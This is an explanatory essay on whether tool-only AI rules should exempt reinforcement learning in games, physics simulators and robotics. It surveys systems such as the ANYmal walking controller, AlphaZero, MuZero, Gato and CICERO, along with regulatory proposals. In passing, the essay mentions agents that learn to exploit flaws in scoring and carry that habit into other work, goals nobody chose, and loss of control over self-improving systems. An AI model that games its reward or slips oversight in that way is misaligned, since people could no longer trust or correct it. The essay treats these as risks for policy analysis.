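# Should a tool-only AI regime cover reinforcement learning in games, physics simulators and robotics?

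## Tool-only rules and the training of agents in games and simulators

A tool-only AI regime permits AI systems used as tools and restricts the building of autonomous general agents, which act on their own across a wide range of tasks. Under such a regime, a hospital could keep its image-reading software and a programmer could keep a coding assistant, but a company could not train a system to do most skilled work unsupervised.

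Reinforcement learning (RL) is a hard case for tool-only rules. RL is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. Researchers who apply it in games, physics simulators and robotics labs produce agents. Many of these agents are narrow, meaning they act on their own but are competent only in one task or a small family of tasks. Examples include a program that plays Go and a controller that keeps a robot dog on its feet. Rule-makers could exempt this training, cover all of it, or cover only some of it.

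### What supporters of such rules fear

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for restriction because of the danger in combining three properties: high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Many existing systems have one or two of these. Aguirre is concerned about systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts, because they could replace people wholesale.

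The case for tool-only rules rests partly on predictability. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step to improve a score. Nobody specifies how the network should do its task or can work out its method afterwards by reading the weights. This matters less in a narrow system. A strong chess program makes moves that no person could foresee, but it only plays chess. With a general system, even the range of things it can do is hard to foresee. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it picked up abilities they had neither planned nor predicted. Autonomy makes this worse because an agent acts without a person first deciding what to do with its output, as happens with a passive system.

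The harms Aguirre lists include the concentration of power in a few companies, mass automation of cognitive work, easier access to weapons of mass destruction, war between states that fear a rival's lead, and loss of control over systems that improve themselves. Aguirre thinks many of these harms would remain even if developers learned to make AI reliably do what people want. The proposed remedies include caps on computation and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, with lighter treatment for other systems.

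### The training loop

RL has the same basic structure whether the agent plays chess or walks. At each step, the policy, a trained function that is usually a neural network, receives an observation and outputs an action. The environment, which is the game, simulator or task setting, changes in response and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. After a batch of these steps, a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, and the loop repeats with the updated policy.

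Each pass through the loop has a few more parts for a simulated robot. In *mjlab*, open-source software for robot learning (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the program sends the policy's action to the simulated motors and advances the physics by several small time steps. It then checks whether the robot has fallen or run out of time, adds up the reward, and returns any robot that has finished to a starting position. It may issue a new command, such as a different walking speed, or push the robot. Finally, it computes the next observation.

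The policy update needs some way of crediting an action for rewards that arrive later. The usual target is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Most of the robot work described below uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much discounted reward is still to come from any given situation. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes it more probable in that situation; if it turns out worse, less probable. A limit on each update removes the benefit of shifting an action's probability very far at once, which keeps a single lucky batch from wrecking the policy.

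### Games, simulators and physical robots

Games are the oldest of the three main families of environment. In a board game, the observation is the position, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward usually comes only at the end, as a win or a loss. In a video game, the observation may be the screen image and the actions button presses. Games suit RL because their rules are exact, a computer can run many copies at once, and a program can play against itself as many times as the computing budget allows. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) names Go, chess, StarCraft and Dota as games in which RL with neural networks had reached superhuman play.

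A physics simulator computes how bodies move when motors, gravity and collisions act on them. MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", is an open-source engine for simulating jointed bodies that touch things. *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) describes it as widely used in robotics, biomechanics and machine learning. The chipmaker NVIDIA makes a rival family of simulators called Isaac.

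Isaac Gym, the 2021 member of that family, cut the hardware and time needed to train agents in simulation. Earlier set-ups ran the physics on ordinary processors (CPUs) and the neural network on a graphics processor (GPU), and copied data between them at every step. OpenAI used almost 30,000 CPU cores in this way to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Isaac Gym runs both the physics and the network on one GPU. With it, Makoviychuk and colleagues matched an earlier OpenAI result on a related task, turning a cube in a robot hand, in about an hour. OpenAI had needed 30 hours with 384 sixteen-core CPUs and eight GPUs.

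Its successor, described in NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025), adds realistic camera images and a wider range of simulated sensors. According to the paper, roboticists use simulation because data from physical robots is slow and expensive to collect, and because nobody wants to stage the events that matter most for safety, such as high-speed collisions and hardware faults. The uses now extend well beyond walking. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) mentions wheeled robots that practise controlled drifting and a robot soccer environment that runs thousands of matches in parallel. The soccer environment belongs as much with the games as with the physics simulators.

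Training can also take place on the physical robot. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk this way, and they note that long trial and error can damage legged robots. A physical robot also cannot run faster than real time, and a lab rarely owns more than a few, so the algorithm has to learn more from each step. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs only a modest number of trials. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reduced the learning time to 20 minutes, also training a four-legged robot directly.

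In the more common route, called sim-to-real, engineers train the policy in simulation and then run it on the physical robot. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) reduce this to four steps: build a simulation that matches the real setting, write a reward function for the behaviour wanted, train, and deploy. The reward function tends to take the most rounds, because RL is good at finding policies that collect reward but often behave in odd ways the engineers did not expect. They then revise the reward and train again. The group put policies onto six kinds of robot in under eight weeks, with mixed results. An arm that picked up a small block using camera images succeeded in all 12 real-world trials. A robot hand turning a cube completed a median of 3.5 rotations before failing.

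### A four-legged robot learns to walk

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot that ANYbotics builds for industrial maintenance. The controller had to follow commands for speed and heading over rough ground, slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Robotics labs still follow the pattern this work set, and the team published nearly every detail.

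The policy receives 156 numbers at each step. Forty-eight of them describe the robot and its orders:

- the speed and rotation of its body, and the direction of gravity;
- the position and speed of its twelve joints;
- the policy's own previous action;
- the commanded velocities.

The other 108 values are terrain height measurements sampled from a grid around the body. The input includes no camera images or language.

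The network outputs a target position for each of the twelve joints fifty times a second, and a simple controller in each motor converts the target into a torque. The network is small. Makoviychuk and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the walking paper, report the same terrain task with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. Their version used 140 terrain heights instead of 108, but with either input a network of that size has about a quarter of a million weights.

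The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. All nine weights are multiplied by the length of a time step.

| What the term measures | Effect on reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the commanded forward and sideways speed | adds | 1 |
| Match to the commanded turning speed | adds | 0.5 |
| Time each foot spends in the air, relative to half a second | adds for longer steps | 2 |
| Vertical movement of the body | subtracts | 4 |
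| Rolling and pitching of the body | subtracts | 0.05 |
| Joint speed and acceleration | subtracts | 0.001 |
| Motor torque | subtracts | 0.00002 |
| Abrupt changes in the joint targets | subtracts | 0.25 |
| Collisions, such as a knee hitting a step | subtracts | 0.001 |

The weights can't be compared directly because the quantities have different units. The two terms for matching commands use the function exp(−error²/0.25). A robot that walks at exactly the commanded speed gets 1, one that is off by half a metre per second gets 0.37, and one that is off by a full metre per second gets about 0.02. No term prescribes a gait, but the policy settled on a trot every time. The trot often had flaws, such as a dragging leg, and Rudin and colleagues had to adjust the weights to get a policy fit for the physical robot.

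Training started from scratch, with random weights. The simulator ran 4,096 robots side by side on one GPU. For each policy update, every robot ran for 24 time steps, about half a second of walking, which gave a batch of 98,304 steps. Training finished after 1,500 updates, in under 20 minutes. Together the robots had taken about 147 million time steps, or 34 days of continuous walking, although each robot had walked for only 12 minutes. Earlier policies that used terrain sensing to walk over difficult ground took between 82 and 120 hours to train.

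The discount factor was 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second ahead counted for about 60% as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds ahead for less than 1%. Training therefore shaped what the robot does over the next few seconds and very little beyond that.

Two additions made the trained policy usable outside the simulator. First, training followed a schedule of rising difficulty, modelled on the levels of a video game. A robot that crossed its patch of terrain moved to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the distance its commanded speed required moved back to an easier one. Stairs grew from 5 to 20 centimetres and slopes from flat to 25 degrees. Second, the simulator varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the measurements and pushed each robot every ten seconds, so that the policy could not depend on one exact version of the physics.

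In simulation, the trained policy climbed 20-centimetre stairs, close to the limit of what the robot's legs allow, almost without failure. The physical ANYmal also walked up and down stairs, but less robustly. Rudin and colleagues capped its speed at 0.6 metres per second because its laser-built map of the ground was far from perfect. The policy learned only in the simulator and did not change once it was on the robot. The same training method also worked for other simulated robots, but each needed its own training run, and a two-legged one also needed an extra reward term before it would walk.

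Five years later, the training method is much the same. *SleepWalking* (2026) trains a robot to climb stairs without terrain sensing, again with PPO, 4,096 simulated robots and 98,304 steps per update, on a single consumer graphics card. The main change to the policy network is a memory of recent steps, which makes up for the missing terrain measurements.

A language model trained by RL to use a computer goes through the same loop, but it typically observes a picture of the screen and an instruction in plain words. Its actions are mouse clicks and keystrokes, and its reward depends on whether the task got done, for example whether the right file exists or the booking went through. The policy is a general model, meaning one pretrained on broad data that can do many unrelated tasks. By Aguirre's figures, it may have up to trillions of weights, several million times as many as the walking controller.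 It could write code and summarise documents before the RL, and it normally still can afterwards. A computer is also a much wider environment than a staircase, since a system with access to a screen and keyboard can do almost any office job and a good deal of harm. Despite these differences, a rule based only on whether a system was trained with RL, or only on whether it acts without supervision, would treat the robot dog's controller and the computer-using model alike.

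### The argument for exemption

Those who would write a carve-out, an explicit exemption, for RL in games, simulators and robotics can rest it on four premises.

1. The danger lies in generality joined to autonomy. A tool-only regime exists to prevent systems that could take over human work at large or slip out of human control, and autonomy within a single task does not lead there.
2. The agents that come out of this training are not general. The ANYmal policy turns 156 numbers into twelve joint targets. It has no input through which anyone could ask it for something else.
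3. What these agents learn stays in its domain. Researchers use the word transfer for a change in performance or behaviour on tasks other than those trained on, and the premise is that skill at walking or at StarCraft produces little or none of it elsewhere.
4. Covering this training would cost much and be hard to enforce. It would draw in university groups, game studios and makers of inspection robots. An inspector would be looking for runs that can finish within half an hour on one graphics card, using software that anyone can download.

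If all four hold, covering the training would burden useful work without reducing the danger the regime was written for.

### The argument for coverage

The opposing argument has three premises, and it starts from the environments and not from the agents.

1. Developers now train general models in these same environments. The documentation of RLinf, a software library for RL, gives an example in RLinf's *Embodiment Configuration*. It lists settings for training OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, which is a general model that takes in images and instructions and puts out robot actions. The settings specify an image of 224 by 224 pixels going in and seven numbers per action coming out, for a robot arm.
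2. Skills, habits or methods carry over. A general model might become a better planner by playing strategy games. It might also pick up a habit of exploiting flaws in the scoring and keep that habit in other work. Even if neither happens, researchers may work out a training method on simulated robots and later apply it to a general agent.
3. An exemption by domain would shelter that training. If the law exempts "games" or "simulation", a company could place its most capable general model in a game, train it there to act autonomously over long stretches, and remain within the letter of the exemption.

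If these hold, a carve-out for games and simulators would leave open a route to the kind of agent the regime forbids.

The two arguments contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about whether what an agent learns in training will carry over to other tasks. Both sides can be right about their own example, since a policy trained from scratch to walk can be as narrow as the case for exemption requires, even if a general model is training in a copy of the same simulator. Training methods spread through researchers and published code regardless of what the agent has learned.

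## What it means for an agent to be narrow

The argument for exempting games and simulators assumes that the agents they produce are narrow. People use "narrow" for at least four properties, and an agent can have some without the others.

### Four senses of "narrow"

- The task is narrow when training scores the agent on a single objective, such as winning at chess or following walking commands.
- The interface is narrow when the agent's observations and actions fit only one setting, so that nobody could give it a different job without rebuilding its inputs or outputs.
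- The origin is narrow when developers trained the agent from scratch, starting from random weights and not from a general model, and used only data from its own task. Random weights alone are not enough, because a large language model also starts from them before its developers train it on a huge range of text.
- The measured competence is narrow when the agent does no better than an untrained one on tasks outside its training.

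The ANYmal walking controller is narrow in every sense. It learned one task from random weights, its inputs and outputs fit one robot, and it can only walk.

A narrow interface guarantees narrow competence, since an agent can't attempt a task that it has no way to observe or act on. A narrow task doesn't guarantee narrow competence. Language models, for example, learn mostly from one objective, predicting the next word. Some people call them narrow AI for that reason, which Aguirre considers misleading because predicting text well takes many different abilities.

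Of the four properties, a regulator can learn three from the training plan before the run begins: the task, the interface and the origin. The regulator can measure the fourth, competence, only by testing the finished agent, and the result depends on which tests somebody thought to run. Aguirre defines narrow AI by both task and competence, as AI that developers train for a particular task or small set of tasks, that needs retraining for new ones and that has a narrow scope of capability. A regulator therefore couldn't apply the full definition until training had finished.

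### General algorithms that produce narrow agents

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a board-game program that learns by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and gives out a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A tree search uses both to look ahead, with 800 simulations per move during training, and arrives at better move probabilities, π. After each game, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

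(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Reducing the first term brings the estimate closer to the result, and reducing the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search. The last term keeps the weights small. Nothing in the formula refers to any particular game.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) ran this method on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They used the same settings for all three games except the amount of random exploration. The chess version overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

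However, they trained a separate network for each game from random weights, and the networks have different input and output sizes. The chess network reads an 8-by-8 board and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves. The shogi network reads a 9-by-9 board and has 11,259 moves, and the Go network reads a 19-by-19 board and has 362. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. In these formats, none of its outputs represents a Go move.

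AlphaZero is therefore a general algorithm, a training procedure that works on many tasks. A general agent is a single set of trained weights that can do many tasks. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) stress this distinction in *A Generalist Agent* and observe that RL researchers commonly use the same network design across tasks, but with different weights for each.

AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game for its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of the network turns recent observations into an internal state. A second predicts the next internal state and the reward that would follow a candidate action, and a third estimates good moves and the likely outcome. The search runs entirely on these predictions.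 MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on 57 Atari video games, a standard test set for RL.

An Atari agent's interface doesn't show how many games it can play well. MuZero receives the last 32 screen images and chooses among at most 18 joystick actions, whichever game is running. Someone could plug a network trained on *Ms. Pac-Man* into any of the other 56 games without changing its inputs or outputs, but it would still have been trained only on *Ms. Pac-Man*. Transfer experiments can test whether such a network does anything useful outside its training, though some of them only compare levels within a single game.

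Aguirre's table of AI types lists MuZero as general-purpose AI, alongside language models such as GPT-4 and Claude. It defines that category as systems adaptable to various tasks, including some they were not specifically trained for. This definition fits the MuZero algorithm but not any of the networks it produced for these games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a project that applied the algorithm to video compression. A regulator who copied the table without specifying whether "MuZero" meant the algorithm or the networks could put an Atari-playing network in the same legal class as a large language model.

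DreamerV3 extended the range of a single algorithm much further. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions. A second network, the actor, learns from short sequences generated by the world model, while a critic estimates how well they will turn out. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) applied DreamerV3 with the same settings to more than 150 tasks, including simulated robots, Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. The agents were again separate, each trained on one GPU. Hafner and colleagues left training a single world model across all domains to future work.

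Researchers have since used the same algorithm for other purposes, as in *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists DreamerV4 as a successor, but DreamerV3 remains a common reference point. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as representative of its class.

DreamerV3's best-known result came in Minecraft, an open-world video game. To find a diamond there, a player has to obtain twelve items in order, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues compare their agent with two others that differ from it in origin and interface:

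- DreamerV3 started from random weights, saw no human play, and learned to find diamonds in nine days on one GPU.
- VPT learned by imitating people's keyboard and mouse actions in Minecraft. RL then improved it until it found diamonds, which took 720 GPUs nine days.
- Voyager sends requests to a language model and acts through a layer of scripts built for the game, with high-level commands in place of key presses. It obtained items about as advanced as DreamerV3's.

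All three are Minecraft agents, so an exemption for Minecraft would cover them. But the language model behind Voyager can also write essays and software.

### Gato: hundreds of tasks in one network

DeepMind's Gato (Reed et al.) is a general agent in the sense that it learned 604 tasks with a single set of 1.2 billion weights. The tasks include playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a physical robot arm.

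Gato's developers converted words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into a single format: sequences of tokens, the small units that language models process. They then trained one network to predict the next word or action, much as developers train a language model. They usually started a task by showing Gato a recorded demonstration of it. The network then produced tokens, which software converted back into text, button presses or motor commands.

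Gato learned by imitation, not by RL. Its game and simulator data came mostly from specialist RL agents, each trained on its own task. A rule that covered only RL training would have covered these narrow specialists but not Gato, the general agent trained on their recordings. Reed and colleagues say Gato could in principle be trained with RL as well.

Gato's developers also tested whether training on many tasks helped it learn new ones. They withheld all data for four tasks, trained a smaller version of Gato on the rest, and then gave it a limited number of demonstrations of each withheld task. Training on all the other data gave the best results on two of them, balancing a pole and a simulated assembly task. On a third, collecting apples in a maze, earlier training in similar mazes was enough. Earlier training gave no benefit on the Atari game *Boxing*, where a network starting from random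 weights seemed to do better. They suggest this is probably because the game's images look very different from the rest of the data.

The full-sized Gato did better on a new task for the physical arm. It had seen the arm stack red blocks on blue ones, and the new task was to stack blue on green. After 500 demonstrations, along with some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato therefore generalized to some new tasks but not others, and a regulator who tested it only on *Boxing* would have called it narrow.

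Later systems have gone further in the same direction. *REGENT* (2024) presents an agent meant to act in new environments without further training by looking up relevant demonstrations. Vision-language-action models apply the single-network approach to robotics.

### CICERO: one game and a language model

Meta's CICERO, from 2022, plays only one game, Diplomacy, but includes a language model. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. Promises are not binding, and most plans need another player's support.

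*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains why self-play alone, the method behind AlphaZero, is not enough for Diplomacy. In a two-player game with a winner and a loser, self-play can in principle find a strategy that nobody can beat. In a game that involves cooperation, agents that practise only with each other may settle on conventions that people do not share. CICERO therefore needed human data. Its language model had 2.7 billion weights and learned first from internet text, then from about 40,000 human games containing nearly 13 million messages.

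The language model does not decide what to do. A separate planner chooses moves, and the two communicate through what the team calls intents. An intent is a set of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it is talking to. During a turn, the parts work together as follows:

1. The planner reads the board and the conversations so far and predicts what each player is likely to do.
2. It picks the best move for CICERO in response. For the other player, it picks the move that would help CICERO most among those the player might plausibly make.
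3. The language model receives this pair of moves, along with the board and the conversation, and writes a message to fit. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the message may ask for support there.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away something useful to an opponent.
5. The planner recalculates after every message sent or received. When time runs out, CICERO plays its latest plan.

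The records of the human games did not include the players' intents, so the team trained another model to infer from a conversation which moves the two players were about to make, and labeled each message with those predictions. The language model could then learn which words go with which plans. Experts checked messages in 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 76% for a version of the language model given neither the board nor the intents.

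The planner's predictions rest on the assumption that each player i wants a strong move but also tends to play as people usually do. It looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ·KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the expected value of the policy for that player, given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ. The policy τᵢ comes from imitating human games, and KL measures how far the two policies differ. With a large λ the planner predicts a typical human move, and with a small λ it predicts the move that serves the player best. Conversation enters through τᵢ. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, withdrawal becomes more likely in τᵢ, but the planner can still predict a betrayal if England would gain enough from one. Self-play RL, held close to human play in a similar way, supplied the estimates of value.

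CICERO entered 40 games in an online league whose players did not know an AI was taking part. It sent 5,277 messages, scored 25.8% on average against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that CICERO wins most of its games but finds that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. CICERO's developers, Bakhtin and colleagues, report that it planned its messages around the current turn's moves and did not model how a conversation might affect a relationship later in the game.

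The systems discussed so far differ from one another in nearly every column below.

| Agent | Task | Interface | Origin | Measured competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal controller | walking on command | one robot | from scratch | one robot |
| AlphaZero chess network | winning at chess | chess only | from scratch | chess only |
| MuZero network for one Atari game | score in one game | fits 57 games | from scratch | tested on its own game |
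| DreamerV3 Minecraft agent | finding a diamond | Minecraft | from scratch | tested on its own task |
| Gato | 604 tasks | text, images, buttons and joints | broad data | broad but uneven |
| CICERO | winning at Diplomacy | game orders and open-ended text | pretrained language model | tested only in Diplomacy |

These studies tested CICERO's negotiating only in Diplomacy. That is weaker evidence of narrowness than testing it on other tasks and seeing it fail. Such a test is unnecessary for the chess network, because its interface rules out every other task.

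### A game that contains a computer

Suppose a studio makes a detective game in which the player can sit down at a desk and use a computer. In the simplest version, clicking on the computer only shows one of four emails. In a richer version, the computer runs a real operating system inside the game, with a code editor, a spreadsheet and a stored copy of part of the web. In a third version, its browser connects to the live internet. In all three versions, an agent playing the game sees a screen and sends mouse movements and key presses.

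The agent's interface has the same format of observations and actions in every version, and an office worker's computer has that format too. If format were the only test, almost any agent that plays a modern video game from the screen would look broad, even if the game consisted only of driving round a track. The definition therefore has to include what the actions can bring about. When the computer is only scenery, no sequence of key presses will produce a working program on it. When the computer is an emulated machine, key presses can produce one, and with the live connection they can also affect people who are not playing.

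What the agent learns also depends on the reward and on whether training starts from scratch or from a general model. If the game with the emulated machine rewards the agent only for finding a knife in the garden, a policy trained from scratch will probably learn to walk to the garden rather than to program, because random key presses almost never produce useful code for RL to reinforce. If the game has levels in which the detective must repair broken software, and the agent is a general model that can already program, training gives it practice in software engineering. DeepMind's SIMA 2 already uses a general language model to play many different video games.

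Conversely, a developer could disguise training for office agents as a game by adding a story and a score to an environment with an inbox, a calendar and simulated colleagues. A studio could sell the result, but the agent would still be practising the same office work.

### What makes something a game

A legal exemption for games would need to define "game", and philosophers have disagreed about whether such a definition exists. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought it a mistake to look for an essence common to all games. He believed that they share only loose family resemblances, as Hurka (2019) explains in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* A court that followed this view would compare each new case with familiar games. The office environment with a story and a score would resemble them in several ways.

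The philosopher Bernard Suits disagreed, and in *What Is a Game?* he offered a definition. To play a game, he argued, is to try to bring about some state of affairs using only the means that the rules allow. The rules exclude more efficient means, and the players accept this because it makes the activity possible. A golfer could get the ball into the hole faster by carrying it there, but that would not be playing golf. Suits (1973) lists four elements: a goal, means of achieving it, rules, and the players' acceptance of the rules for the sake of playing, which he calls the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for game.

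On this definition, whether something is a game depends on the people who play it. A flight simulator can be a game in a living room and professional equipment at a flying school, although the program and the skill are the same. A policy in training doesn't accept rules for the sake of anything. The environment blocks some actions, and training reinforces whichever of the allowed ones earn reward. Huang and Ryall, in *On the Relationship between Philosophy and Game-Playing*, compare Wittgenstein's approach with that of Suits and conclude that the lusory attitude ultimately determines whether something is a game. They also argue that most philosophy is a form of game-playing, which shows how broadly the word can be applied.

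Neither account refers to the skill that an activity develops. Chess and Diplomacy are both board games, so an exemption for board games would treat them alike. But AlphaZero's training in chess produced a network that can evaluate chess positions, while CICERO's training for Diplomacy included writing messages that persuade people to cooperate.

### Generality, autonomy and capability

A narrow agent can act alone and outperform every human at its task. AlphaZero chooses its moves without human approval and plays chess far better than any person, but it can do nothing else. A general chatbot that answers one question at a time has much less autonomy, although it can help with thousands of subjects.

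Gato was very general but only modestly capable. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, but the specialist RL agents that supplied its Atari data still outplayed it, and its conversation was often superficial or wrong. This was partly because Reed and colleagues kept the network small enough to control a robot in real time. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44 games, while Gato did so at 23. At that size, training on more kinds of task made the agent worse at Atari.

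A rule based on generality alone would have restricted Gato, which was mediocre at most of its tasks, and one based on capability alone would have restricted AlphaZero. Aguirre's proposal avoids both results by restricting only systems that combine generality, autonomy and capability, but a regulator would then need a way to measure generality in a system that is still in training.

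## How proposals and laws classify narrow agents

Proposals and laws on AI mostly sort systems by what they can do or by how much computation their training used. They seldom ask what kind of environment a system trained in. Three test cases show how each text would treat narrow agents:

- AlphaZero's Go network, which outplays people at Go and does nothing else;
- the ANYmal walking controller;
- a general language model that a developer trains further, by RL, to play video games.

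Several of the texts set thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of training computation. The walking controller trained for under 20 minutes on one graphics card. Even at 10¹⁴ operations a second, a generous figure, one card could perform only about 10¹⁷ operations in that time.

AlphaZero used far more. To generate the practice games for the Go network, Silver and colleagues ran 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips for 34 hours, or 122,400 seconds. Each chip could do at most 92 trillion operations a second, which puts a ceiling on the total:

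5,000 × (9.2 × 10¹³) × 122,400 ≈ 6 × 10²²

The true figure was probably well below this, because chips rarely run at full speed. The chips also did integer arithmetic, which a strict count of floating-point operations might leave out.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A language model of that size has already used this much computation before it plays any games.

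### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes restricting systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its chapter on what should stay legal, "Engineering the future", names three kinds of system as the least problematic. The first is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, such as an auction-bidding bot. The second is general but neither autonomous nor capable, such as a small language model. The third is "capable but narrow and very controllable", such as the Go program AlphaGo. Aguirre adds that game-playing systems fall well within the proposed limits on computation.

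AlphaZero's Go network is therefore acceptable. The walking controller most likely is too, since it acts on its own but only walks. The language model, however, is already general and may already be highly capable, and RL on long games would add autonomy. Aguirre expects systems with two of the three properties to need "major efforts to manage", and would not allow systems with all three, even if the autonomy came from a game.

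Narrow agents still face some conditions under this scheme. Aguirre wants tools to be under meaningful human control, which includes guarantees that limit what an autonomous system can do. A guarantee here means a stated probability of some event, with a reason to believe it. This is easy for the Go network, which outputs only moves and an estimate of who will win. A walking robot can fall on someone, so its maker would have to measure how often it falls and justify the figure.

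In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, proposed rules based on the three properties. The rules assign each system a risk tier according to how many of the properties it has to a high degree.

| Tier | What triggers it | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none of the three | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | one of the three | nothing | safety audits by national authorities |
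| 2 | two of the three | registration with a national authority | approval of a study that puts a number on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | all three | approval of a safety and security plan | certified proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch |
| 4 | more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | banned | banned |

The ban in the top tier would last until countries agreed to lift it.

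A system has strong autonomy if it can perform "many-step tasks and/or take complex real-world actions" without much human oversight. Robots are among the examples, so the walking controller has strong autonomy. It lacks generality, as do self-driving cars, according to the Institute. Strong intelligence means matching a human expert at the tasks a system does best, and it is hard to say who counts as an expert at walking. ANYmal was less reliable on physical stairs than in simulation. If its performance there falls short of the human standard, the robot is in tier 1, where anyone may train it but national authorities must audit it before deployment. The proposal does not define deployment, so it is unclear whether walking the robot down a university corridor would count.

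A robot that walked as well as a person would be in tier 2, and its developer would have had to register before training, when nobody yet knew how well it would walk.

The Go network clearly has strong intelligence and lacks generality. Whether it counts as autonomous depends on how one reads "and/or". A game of Go often takes more than 200 moves, so it is a many-step task, but none of the moves is a real-world action. If many steps are enough for autonomy, the network is in tier 2 and needs an approved study of the chance that it causes major harm. If autonomy requires real-world action, the network is in tier 1.

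The Institute lists MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence, which puts it in at least tier 2. If playing a long game also counts as autonomy, MuZero has all three properties and belongs in tier 3, which the Institute describes as AGI. Its developers would then need a formal proof of controllability before releasing it. As with Aguirre's table of AI types, a regulator could avoid this result by rating trained networks instead of algorithms.

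The Institute places OpenAI's o3 model in tier 2 because it is general and reasons at a human level. A comparable model that learned to play long games unsupervised would move up to tier 3. Under this proposal, even RL confined to a game can turn a registered system into one that needs advance approval.

The Institute defines "Tool AI" as AI that people can control with a level of assurance that matches its tier. This definition includes some autonomous systems. An audited robot qualifies, and a tier 3 system with the required proofs could also qualify in principle. No country has adopted the tiers.

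### Objecting to agency itself

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed what they call Scientist AI in 2025. They argue that the leading companies are building generalist agents, which plan and act across most of the tasks that people do, and that current training methods can give such agents goals nobody chose. RL is one of those methods, because it reinforces whatever behavior earns reward. Scientist AI would instead explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories and giving probabilities. It could also check on agents by estimating how likely a planned action is to cause harm.

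Bengio's proposal is a research programme rather than a draft law, and it contains no thresholds. He has set up a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue it. It still affects how narrow agents are treated, because it raises the question of whether AI should have goals at all. All three test systems are agents trained to reach a goal, so someone who objected to every form of agency would object to all three.

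Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and what it can do, which they call its affordances. The Go network has a clear goal and great skill but can only place stones on a board. The walking controller can move a heavy machine through a building but plans only a few seconds ahead. The language model has wide knowledge and could take a very wide range of actions outside the game. Game training would strengthen its pursuit of goals, the one element that pretraining on text mostly leaves undeveloped.

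DreamerV3 contains a world model, which only predicts, and an actor, which pursues reward. By this reasoning, a lab could keep the world model and discard the actor. But the two depend on each other during training, because the world model learns from experience that the actor collects.

### Limits on computation, with an exemption for applied research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, holds that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement to prevent that. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Article VIII would separately restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer, but it exempts application-specific work such as "robotics for specific tasks".

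The walking controller is far below both limits. More than 80,000 training runs of its size combined would still be below the monitoring threshold. The exemption also appears to cover the research behind the controller.

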